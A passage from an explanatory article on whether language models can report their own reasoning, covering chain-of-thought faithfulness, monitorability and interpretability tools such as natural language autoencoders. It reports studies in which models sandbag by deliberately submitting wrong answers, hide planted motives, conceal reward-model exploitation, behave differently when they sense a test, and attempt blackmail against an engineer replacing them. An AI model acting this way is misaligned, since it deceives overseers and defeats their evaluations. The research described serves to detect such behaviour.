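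This standard is stricter than the one in the hint experiments, because a chain of thought fails if it mentions the user's politics but states no decision to accommodate them. The measure may also include cases in which the model would have taken the same side anyway. To limit this, Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model took no firm position when it had no information about the user.

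### Describing a method the model did not use

The best-known case of a model misdescribing its own reasoning involves simple addition. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One roughly estimates the sum, and the other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. The model then combines the two results. For example, if the estimate is between 88 and 97, the sum must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

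When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, and add the tens. This method does give 95, but neither of the model's two paths carries a one. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from explanations people have written, and to do addition through the training that made it better at predicting text. Nothing in that training required its explanation to match its calculation. The explanation resembles those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who seemed to consult a general theory of why people prefer things.

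This is a clear example of unreportable knowledge, because English can describe the two paths, as the last two paragraphs did. But the evidence has limits. The researchers traced the paths through a simplified stand-in for the network, which can miss part of what the original does. "How did you get that?" can also be a request to justify the answer, and the school method is a good response to that. The model also produced the sum without writing any steps. If it had written out the carrying first, those tokens would have been part of its input when it computed the answer.

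In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote part of a model's reasoning themselves, so they did not have to trace a hidden process. They asked for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which included Einstein more than 99% of the time. Then they inserted a sentence at the start of the model's chain of thought, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave Einstein out. One version was a crude declaration of hatred for humans, and the other was the superficially reasonable claim that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The model continued from there, and the researchers then asked it why Einstein was not on the list. They repeated this 100 times for each of 50 such lists.

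| Model | Still named the item (hateful / plausible reason) | Gave the planted reason when asked (hateful / plausible) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

The planted sentence clearly changed the lists. But when asked, the models usually gave reasons unrelated to it, such as covering a diversity of fields.

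The last column may understate how often models disclosed the planted reason. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up questions, one for every list with a planted reason. Some of those lists still named the item, so they had no omission to explain. If these all counted as failures to disclose, removing them would raise DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate from 35% to 63% for the plausible reason, but only from 5% to 7% for the hateful one.

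Qwen3-235B gave the plausible reason about four times as often as the hateful one. It could often report a planted reason, so something other than a lack of access must explain much of its failure to report the hateful one. Training that discourages hateful text is an obvious candidate. The researchers also found that directions in the activations associated with flattery and deception were strongly active during the invented explanations. This fits their view that the pattern is systematic, but they did not show that those directions cause the pattern.

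### Can a model detect a change in its own activations?

A correct explanation can also come from general knowledge, so it doesn't prove that a model has access to its own states. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that conversation alone cannot distinguish genuine introspection from invention. Lindsey therefore devised a test, called concept injection, in which the experimenter knows what the correct report is.

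The experimenter first finds a list of numbers $v$ that represents a concept, such as the ocean. One common way is to average the activations for texts about the ocean and subtract the average for other texts. While the model processes a question, the experimenter then replaces an activation $x$ with

$$x' = x + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The question is whether the model notices an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The prompt does not mention the ocean, so a correct answer has to depend on the altered activation.

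Even then, the model may answer without introspection. Adding the ocean direction makes a model more likely to write about the ocean whatever the question is, so it may name the concept without having detected the injection. Naming the concept is therefore less informative than whether the model reports an injection at all, and how often it reports one when there was none.

Lindsey found that models could sometimes notice an injected concept and identify it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, generally did best. In a related test, some models could tell text they had produced from text an experimenter had inserted into their responses, apparently by drawing on activations from before the text appeared. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026)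 notes that philosophers and psychologists still disagree about what introspection is, even in people.

A later experiment suggests that ordinary answers can hide the ability. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and asked about them afterwards. The model denied that anything had happened, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in such models might work, the share of injections the model reported rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. If the prompt had merely encouraged the model to answer yes, false alarms should have risen more.

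Identifying the concept was harder. If all nine possible concepts were equally common, a perfect report would carry $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits of information about which one Kulveit had injected. The better prompt raised the information in the model's reports from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, about a third of the maximum. So the model had some information about what had changed that it could report but left out when given the worse prompt.

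Derek Shiller is more sceptical in *LLM Introspection* (2026). He repeated the main injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that do not involve introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. Assistants may deny having mental states because that is part of how they describe themselves as AIs, whatever is in their activations. Such denials could make a model look less capable of introspection than it is, while other effects could make it look more capable. Shiller still considers the question open. The strongest candidates for introspection are the most capable commercial models, but outside researchers cannot alter their activations, so he thinks it is up to the companies to show that their models are different.

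### Training a model to explain itself

One possible remedy for unreportable knowledge is to train the model to report it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took Llama 3.1 8B and trained a copy of it to answer three types of question about the original:

- What kinds of text activate a given internal feature? If a feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
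- How would the output change if activations from one sentence replaced those in another, for instance if part of "Rome is the capital of" went into "Paris is the capital of"?
- Would the answer change if certain words were missing from the prompt?

The last of these uses the hint experiment for training. The researchers run the original model with and without the words "Hint: B" to see whether its answer changes, then train the copy to predict whether it does. A model that learned to do this reliably could tell a user which parts of a prompt had affected an answer.

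The most complete results are for internal features. A separate model compared the copy's descriptions with reference descriptions and gave them an average score of 76 out of 100. Llama scored 40 without the training, and reusing the description of the most similar feature in the training data scored 59. The copy needed only 0.8% of the training examples to match that method.

Li and colleagues tested whether a model explains itself better than other models do. They trained other models to explain Llama 3.1 8B, then compared them with Llama 3.1 8B itself on whole activations, which had not appeared in training. The score was the correlation between the activation pattern that a description predicts and the real one, multiplied by 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 50 and Qwen3 8B scored 21. Llama 3.1 70B scored 34 at best, despite being much larger and more capable in general.

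However, the slightly older Llama 3 8B scored 49, almost the same as the model itself. The advantage may therefore come from similar activations rather than from a model's special access to its own. Li and colleagues found that explainers did better the more closely they resembled the model they were explaining. Their copy also explains the original model as it was before the extra training, so it isn't strictly explaining itself. The answers used for training come from interpretability tools, so a copy may also learn the tools' mistakes.

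Still, it is direct evidence that some unreportable knowledge can become reportable, and the explanations were in ordinary English.

### Asking a model to rate itself

In some evaluations, a model rates its confidence or mood as a number instead of explaining its answer. Numbers avoid the vagueness of words, so if imprecise language were the main obstacle to accurate self-reports, these ratings should be more accurate than reports in words.

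Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such ratings with probes. They recorded 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, and trained probes for four contrasts: sad or happy, bored or interested, distracted or focused, and impulsive or planning. These labels describe activation patterns that go with text of that kind, and don't imply that a model feels anything. After each turn, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, for instance on how happy it was "right now". They then deleted the question and answer so that neither affected the rest of the conversation.

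The ratings were only weakly related to the probe scores from just before the question. Over the ten turns, the probe scores for happiness, interest and focus fell while the ratings for all three rose. Even where the rating and the earlier probe score were reliably and positively related, the probe score explained only 2% of the variation in the rating.

One reason is that asking a model about its state changes that state. To measure the change, Martorell and Bianchi compared the activation at the start of the model's answer to the rating question with the activation at the start of its reply to the user's real next message. The probe scores differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations between the two points. A question about the length of the previous response shifted the scores by the same amount, even though it didn't mention an inner state. Any abrupt question would probably do the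 same, because the activation at the start of a reply has to prepare that particular reply.

The ratings did follow the probe scores, but much more closely when the scores were measured after the question than before it. Where the relation was reliable, the later scores explained 13.6% of the variation in the ratings. Shifting activations along the probe's direction also moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. So the models do use this information when they choose a number, but mostly in the form it takes after the question has changed it.

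The ratings also did not reliably distinguish one state from another. A rating followed the probe for the same state more closely than the probes for the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating followed the probe for interest far more closely than the probe for happiness. The ratings changed little when the models rated how the user seemed instead of themselves. Neither problem was smaller in the larger models, although none of the models was large by current standards. Using an exact scale from 0 to 9 did not make the reports accurate.

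### When incomplete reasoning is still useful

A chain of thought can be useful without being complete. Someone checking for errors or misconduct needs it to reveal those problems, but doesn't need a full list of what influenced the answer. Researchers call the ability to reveal such problems monitorability, to distinguish it from faithfulness. A chain of thought may omit a harmless influence and still expose a serious problem, or it may be accurate in what it includes but leave out the fact a reader needed.

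The best argument for monitorability is that when a task needs more consecutive steps than a model's layers allow, the text the model writes is part of the computation. Within a single run, information passes only upwards through the layers, so a model with 32 layers can perform only a limited number of operations one after another. The activations at earlier positions don't remove this limit, because each layer can read only what the layers below it have produced. To go further, the model has to write a token, which enters the next run at the bottom layer. To multiply two long numbers, for example, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

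A model can follow a hint in almost no steps, because it only has to copy a letter. This makes the hint experiments a hard test of faithfulness, but they are a poor guide to what happens when a model has to plan something complicated. Anthropic says of its own study that the questions were not difficult enough to require a chain of thought, and that on harder tasks a model might be unable to avoid mentioning its real reasoning. The experiment by Hao and colleagues partly supports this argument. A single planted sentence changed most of the lists, which shows that a model can depend on its written reasoning, but not that it writes down all the reasoning it depends on.

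Gema and colleagues measured how much reading the chain of thought helps a monitor. They gave GPT-5.6-Luna the conversations about personal leanings and had it rate how far each answer had been tailored to the user. With both the chain of thought and the answer, its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73. The chain of thought accounted for 0.01 to 0.02 of that when the leaning came from the user's message, and gave no detectable benefit when it came through a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 0.02 to 0.03 in every condition. These gains are small, but tailoring an answer to someone's politics is another task that doesn't require written steps.

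How useful the text is also depends on whether its words keep their ordinary meanings. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The study found words such as "marinade", "overshadow" and "watchers" far more often than normal in the reasoning of some OpenAI models. These words often had several meanings and were hard to interpret. This doesn't prove that the models have a private language, and the study also found cases in which the reasoning was clear. In one, a model listed all ten correct answers to a test in its chain of thought and then submitted only five, changing two of them to wrong ones. A reader could tell this was deliberate only because the chain of thought contained the right answers.

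Such cases may become rarer. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. The argument from limited layers also weakens as models improve, because a model that can do more in a single run has to write down less.

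## How much of a model's internal state can be put into English?

If models write down less of their reasoning, people who want to follow it will have to read more of it from the activations. A probe detects only what a researcher has thought to look for. Anthropic published two methods in 2026 that don't require researchers to choose this in advance. The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a list of words, and a natural language autoencoder turns it into a few short paragraphs of English.

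### The words a model is ready to use

The Jacobian lens describes an activation by its effect on what the model may later write. If someone slightly changes one number halfway up the network, the change passes through the remaining layers. It alters the last activation at that position and at every later one, and so alters the probabilities of the tokens there. On a single prompt, the effect depends on what that prompt happens to be about. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, therefore average it over many prompts, which leaves the words that an activation tends to favour in general. For each layer $\ell$ they compute

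$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,\,t}}\right],$$

where $x_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The average covers all positions $t$, all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its typical contribution to the final layer. The network's own last step then gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are the reading. The logit lens, which revealed the secret words of the Taboo models, is the same calculation without $J_\ell$. It works less well in earlier layers, where activations have a different format from the last one.

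The method gives each token its own direction, a list of numbers $v$. Adding $v$ to an activation makes the model more likely to use that token at some point. A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so enough of these directions could reproduce almost any activation, and saying that words can express it would then mean little. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, which is about how many are active above chance at a typical position. The J-space is the set of activations that so few directions can build. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, it never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations beyond what random directions would explain.

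That small part has a large effect on some tasks. When the model completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the spider direction and the ant direction the activation contained, $c_{\text{spider}}$ and $c_{\text{ant}}$, and exchanged the two amounts:

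$$x' = x + (c_{\text{spider}} - c_{\text{ant}})(v_{\text{ant}} - v_{\text{spider}}).$$

The rest of the activation stayed the same. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unspoken middle step produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer directly. The model therefore seems to use "spider" before it has worked out the number of legs, which suggests that the swap doesn't work just because the spider direction contains some of the direction for "8".

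A token direction may also be only one of several ways the model represents a spider. To test this, the researchers estimated the model's full representation of a concept by averaging activations, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They repeated the swap with each part on two tasks. In one, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. In the other, it had to answer two-step questions.

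| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the top five outputs | Two-step question: new answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Token directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the full representation for the naming task, and 10–15% for the two-step questions. Even the remainder's small effect depended on the J-space. It almost vanished when the researchers prevented the swapped concept from reappearing there in later layers (last row).

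### What still works without the J-space

Other behaviour doesn't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

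They found something similar with line length. A model that continues a text with regular line breaks has to track how many characters it has written. While it did this, no numbers appeared near the top of the lens, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number words appeared at 20 positions and the model answered 46. The same swap changed its answer to 65. The results were similar across 11 passages.

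The model reports the count correctly when asked. But the number it reports and the number that determines the line break can differ, because a change that corrupts one leaves the other intact. A correct self-report can therefore come from a different copy of the information than the one that controlled the behaviour. If the essay-marking model works like this, it could describe the writer's background accurately from one copy while the mark depended on another.

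The researchers also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each token they removed the ten most active token directions across a band of layers, but kept those for any word the model was about to write. With the heaviest suppression, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets dropped well below that of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgements and finding answers in a passage was almost unaffected. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, which supports the argument that written reasoning replaces some internal work.

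Psychologists commonly treat the ability to put something into words as a sign that a person has conscious access to it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of the brain inspired the study, discuss this criterion with colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They point out that the lens identifies what the model could report if asked, whether or not it does. That is close to the boundary between unstated and unreportable knowledge. They also suspect that the model's access to its own processes is as limited as a person's, though they say there is still little evidence for this. They cite the finding that Claude described the school method of addition when it had used another. In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, replicates some of the results on an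 open-weight model.

The lens gives only a rough version of this boundary. Every direction belongs to a single token, so "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in a text) appears as two words. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. In roughly the first third of the layers the readings are mostly noise, and the researchers can't make sense of some later ones. The method also can't detect a concept that has no word, because it measures only effects on words. Such a concept would count toward the other 90%, alongside grammar and bookkeeping.

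### Translating an activation into sentences

A natural language autoencoder can express relations that a list of words leaves out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. One round works as follows:

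1. The researchers record an activation $x$ at one layer and scale it to a standard length.
2. They insert $x$ into the verbalizer's prompt, in a place where the list of numbers for a word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes a description $z$ of four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in all.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that $x$ came from, reads $z$ and produces an estimate $\hat{x}$.
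4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the error.

The error, averaged over many activations and descriptions, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2,$$

and the fraction of variance explained compares it with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

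A description can score well on this formula without being true, or even being English. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE went up. The researchers therefore begin by training both copies on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which reads short pieces of text and writes down what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. This alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that the reconstructor can use and penalizes it for straying too far from its earlier way of writing. The finished autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

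The warm start keeps the descriptions readable, but it means the verbalizer learned from another model's guesses how to describe a model's internal state. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces biases they did not study carefully.

### Checking the descriptions

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can use it to intervene on the model. They edit a description, reconstruct activations from the original and edited versions, and add the difference to the model's own activation. They tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the description already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model was planning its rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. In one run, the second line then became "His hunger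 was like a ferocious mouse".

The edit worked about half the time, and some completions were strange, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme in Opus 4.6 did not change. The same replacement worked consistently in Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The description is therefore connected to something the model uses, but the rebuilt activation does not always work in place of the original.

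The word "mouse" was in the edited description, so the change may simply have made the model more likely to write it. Another experiment avoids this problem because its edit did not name any number. The user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of one token and altered the activation to match. Odd answers became more common, and the increase was larger than a random change produced. However, small changes to the prompt affect how often the model gives even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public interface.

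A verbalizer and a reconstructor that are trained together might also develop a private code, in which ordinary-looking phrases carry information that a human reader would miss. Rewording the descriptions should destroy such a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow as training went on, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

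The FVE fell much further when the researchers condensed a description to two or three sentences or removed its contradictions. They expected this, because both changes remove information. But the result also means that contradictory statements, which cannot all be true, can help rebuild the activation.

Many statements in the descriptions are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer produced the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a specific chronicle. Training did not reduce the rate of false claims about the text. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to identify individual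 false claims. All these checks concern what was in the text. It is harder to establish how often the verbalizer's claims about what the model is doing with the text are wrong, because nobody has a written record of that to check them against.

### Is the missing share knowledge without words?

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 means that the reconstruction loses 20–40% of the variation in the activations. FVE measures squared distance, which has no fixed relation to knowledge, so this loss can't be read as the share of a model's knowledge that English cannot express. Suppose an activation of the essay-marking model has two independent parts. One records the position in the text and has a variance of 9. The other records whether the writer is a native speaker and has a variance of 1. A description that captures only the position has an FVE of 0.9 but misses the one fact that affected the mark, while a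 description that captures only whether the writer is a native speaker has an FVE of 0.1.

The J-space holds at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal state but most of what the model needs for two-step questions. In principle, a description with an FVE of 0.8 could therefore leave out the entire J-space. The missing 20% could also consist entirely of details that affect nothing.

The autoencoders' results also give reason to doubt that FVE measures knowledge. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests of whether its descriptions contained known facts about the text or the model's behaviour. This is not a controlled comparison, because the three models differ. On one of the five tests, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's score rose only from 83% to 86% during the training after the warm start.

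The loss has several more ordinary explanations:

- The description may contain the information while the reconstructor fails to convert it back. FVE measures the two together.
- The text is short. At less than 16 bits per token, as with GPT-2's vocabulary, 500 tokens carry less than 8,000 bits. An activation of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 65,000. No text of that length could copy it exactly, whether in English or in a formal language with an equally large vocabulary.
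- Some of the variation may be noise, or detail that no later layer uses.
- Training stopped at an arbitrary point. FVE rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, with no sign in that trend of a limit set by English.

Not everything the reconstructor recovers is stated in the text. If a description mentions Korean history, the reconstructor can fill in patterns that usually accompany that topic in the model's activations, including ones nobody has a name for.

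To show that some of the loss is inexpressible knowledge, researchers would have to isolate a pattern in it, show that changing the pattern changes the model's behaviour, and then fail to describe the pattern even with a longer text and a better reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some information may be impossible to verbalize. Their example is a model that cannot name its hidden trigger, although researchers can detect the trigger by other means. Once researchers find the trigger, they can describe it in English, so it is expressible even though the model cannot report it.

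### Unspoken awareness of being tested

The most practical use of these methods so far is to find out whether a model suspects that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, the test is worthless. Asking the model afterwards is unreliable, because it could first suspect a test when it rereads the conversation to answer, or it might answer dishonestly.

Another option is an activation oracle, a model that researchers train to answer questions about activations, such as what language a text is in. They must train it on activations for which they already know the answer, for instance because they told the assistant to talk about quantum mechanics. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently made up answers. When asked about a request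 to bypass electronic locks, one gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. An oracle can also guess from the question, whereas a verbalizer that mentions a test does so without being asked about one.

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is going to replace it and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 decides not to. Its written reasoning doesn't mention a test, but an English description of one of its activations includes the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

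To measure this, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as aware if any token's description referred to a test. Even if only one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware, so the researchers also applied the rule to real programming sessions. It flagged 2 of 50, both conversations about designing tests. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and in seven of those ten the models never mentioned a test in their output.

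They then tried three ways of changing how likely the model was to think it was being tested:

- They compared evaluations with ordinary use. The rate was generally higher in evaluations.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more natural. An exam question about a chemical compound, for example, became a message from someone who had just made it in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same each time, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.
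- They shifted the activations towards or away from a direction associated with testing. They had found this direction by comparing a prompt that said a test was under way with a similar prompt that did not. In all six evaluations they tried, the rate moved the way they had pushed.

These results make it hard to dismiss the descriptions as invention. But the rate is a poor measure of how strongly the model suspects a test, because it depends on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. In the blackmail evaluation, this rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, partly because the sampled tokens often missed the passage where the model did so.

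### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can fully meet the training objective and still be wrong about what the activation does. Suppose a verbalizer writes that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning those words may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If so, the claim about softening bad news adds nothing to the score. Deleting it, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

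They apply the same argument to awareness of being tested. They think the three manipulations show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but not that this state is a belief about being tested. The state could instead reflect that a prompt seems artificial or is formatted like a benchmark, and the manipulations would affect it in the same way.

They are right that the score rewards a false statement if it brings the reconstruction closer, so we would expect false claims to persist throughout training, as they did. Their point about awareness is strong against two of the three manipulations, since a more natural prompt is also less like a benchmark. It is weaker against the third, because the researchers obtained their direction by comparing a prompt stating that a test was under way with a matched prompt, which makes benchmark formatting an unlikely explanation.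 When they pushed activations away from this direction, mentions of a test in the descriptions became rarer, which suggests that the state behind those mentions has something to do with testing. Whether that state is a belief is a separate question. It counts as knowledge in the functional sense if it affects behaviour.

Gurnee and colleagues provide evidence of such an effect without using a verbalizer. They removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and similar words from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In most runs the model still refused, usually on ethical grounds. So recognizing that the scenario was artificial was one of the things that kept it from blackmail. The words on the list fit both "this is fiction" and "this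 is a test", and the experiment does not separate the two. Either would be a reason to doubt that the test predicts behaviour in real use.

Descriptions have also led researchers to explanations they could confirm by other means. In one case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and was relying on that, and an analysis of which internal features influenced the output supported this. In another case, an early version of the model replied in Russian to an English message. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original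 language.

Šekrst and Geld accept that such checks work for ordinary behaviour. They worry that nobody has an independent record of what a deceptive model intends, so the checks are least available for deception, where people most need them. They propose editing the part of a description that gives a state's purpose, as in the rabbit experiment. If the edit does not change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support that part. If it does, researchers can apply the change to the model and see whether it behaves as the edited description predicts. They also want descriptions to separate claims that identify a state from claims about its purpose, and to mark untested claims about purpose as hypotheses.

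### A hidden motive that researchers had planted

Researchers can directly test claims about a model's purpose by using a model whose secret motive they already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. According to this study, reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, share 52 odd preferences, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to discover both the odd behaviour and the reason for it, which is that the model knows it is exploiting errors in how its answers are scored.

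Agents that could only talk to the model and read the autoencoder's descriptions could find the motive behind the model's habits without seeing any of the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits but not the motive, and did not reliably help. In one condition, the descriptions didn't help either. Agents that could search the model's original training text found the invented documents almost immediately.

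This is better evidence about purpose than the reconstruction score, because the researchers knew the right answer. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the model it was describing, so it had learned about the fictional study too. It could have supplied the motive from what it had learned instead of reading it from the activation, just as a complex probe may compute an answer that the network never used. However, a verbalizer for a layer two-thirds of the way up mentioned the odd preferences but not reward models, while one for a layer just below the middle mentioned both. The layer should have made less difference if the verbalizer were only repeating what it had learned. An auditor who had chosen the later layer would have found the odd preferences but not the reason for them.

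## Do models use concepts for which people have no words?

A verbalizer can describe an activation only with existing words, which is a problem if the model's concepts differ from people's. The position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) assumes that they do. It treats interpretability as communication between two parties with different concepts, and proposes that researchers coin new words for the concepts that do not match.

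One of their reasons is that familiar names mislead. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a single number inside a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Readers of that name will assume that the network groups texts as people do, even in cases nobody has checked. A new name would not invite that assumption. The new word also has to be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and "thing" applies to so much that it conveys almost nothing.

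### Training a new word

A model represents each token at its input by a list of numbers called an embedding. To add a word, Hewitt and colleagues add a token to the vocabulary and give it the embedding of an existing word as a starting point. They then write prompts $x$ that contain the new word, and pair each with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. Training solves

$$\min_{e_w}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(x, y^+, y^-)\bigr],$$

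where $e_w$ is the new embedding. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the preferred response becomes more probable, both relative to the rejected one and relative to its probability before training. Everything else in the model stays frozen, so it treats a prompt without the new word exactly as before.

They tried this on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. When they asked the ordinary model for a tiramisu recipe of 600 to 1,000 words, the recipe was 344 words too short, and the model never met the length limits on the test questions. They then trained a new version of the word "ensure" on 700 instructions with responses of the right length. With the new word in the same sentence, the model met the limits much more often.

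A second new word, trained on responses that differed from earlier responses to the same question, stood for diversity. In the test, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten attempts 69% of the time, but without the word Gemma favoured 5 and 7 so heavily that its chance was only about 20% after a hundred attempts. With the word, its guesses were far more varied.

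Length and diversity are human concepts that the researchers taught to the model. In a third experiment, they tried to learn a concept from the model. Gemma wrote seven responses to each of 50 instructions and rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained a new word on the contrast between the highest-rated and lowest-rated responses, so that it stood for whatever Gemma rates highly. When they used the word to ask for "extremely" good responses, Gemma rated the results 3.8 on average. When they asked for "extremely not" good ones, which they had never trained it to produce, the average was 3.2. In response to a recipe request, the "good" answer was effusive and the "bad" one was a refusal. The difference in ratings is small, and ordinary English can describe what the researchers learned from these two answers.

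In principle, the same procedure could help with the nameless pattern in the essay-marking example. Researchers could train a word on pairs of essays that differ in the pattern. Teachers would still have to learn what the word means from examples, but the model could write as many as they needed.

### Asking the model what the word means

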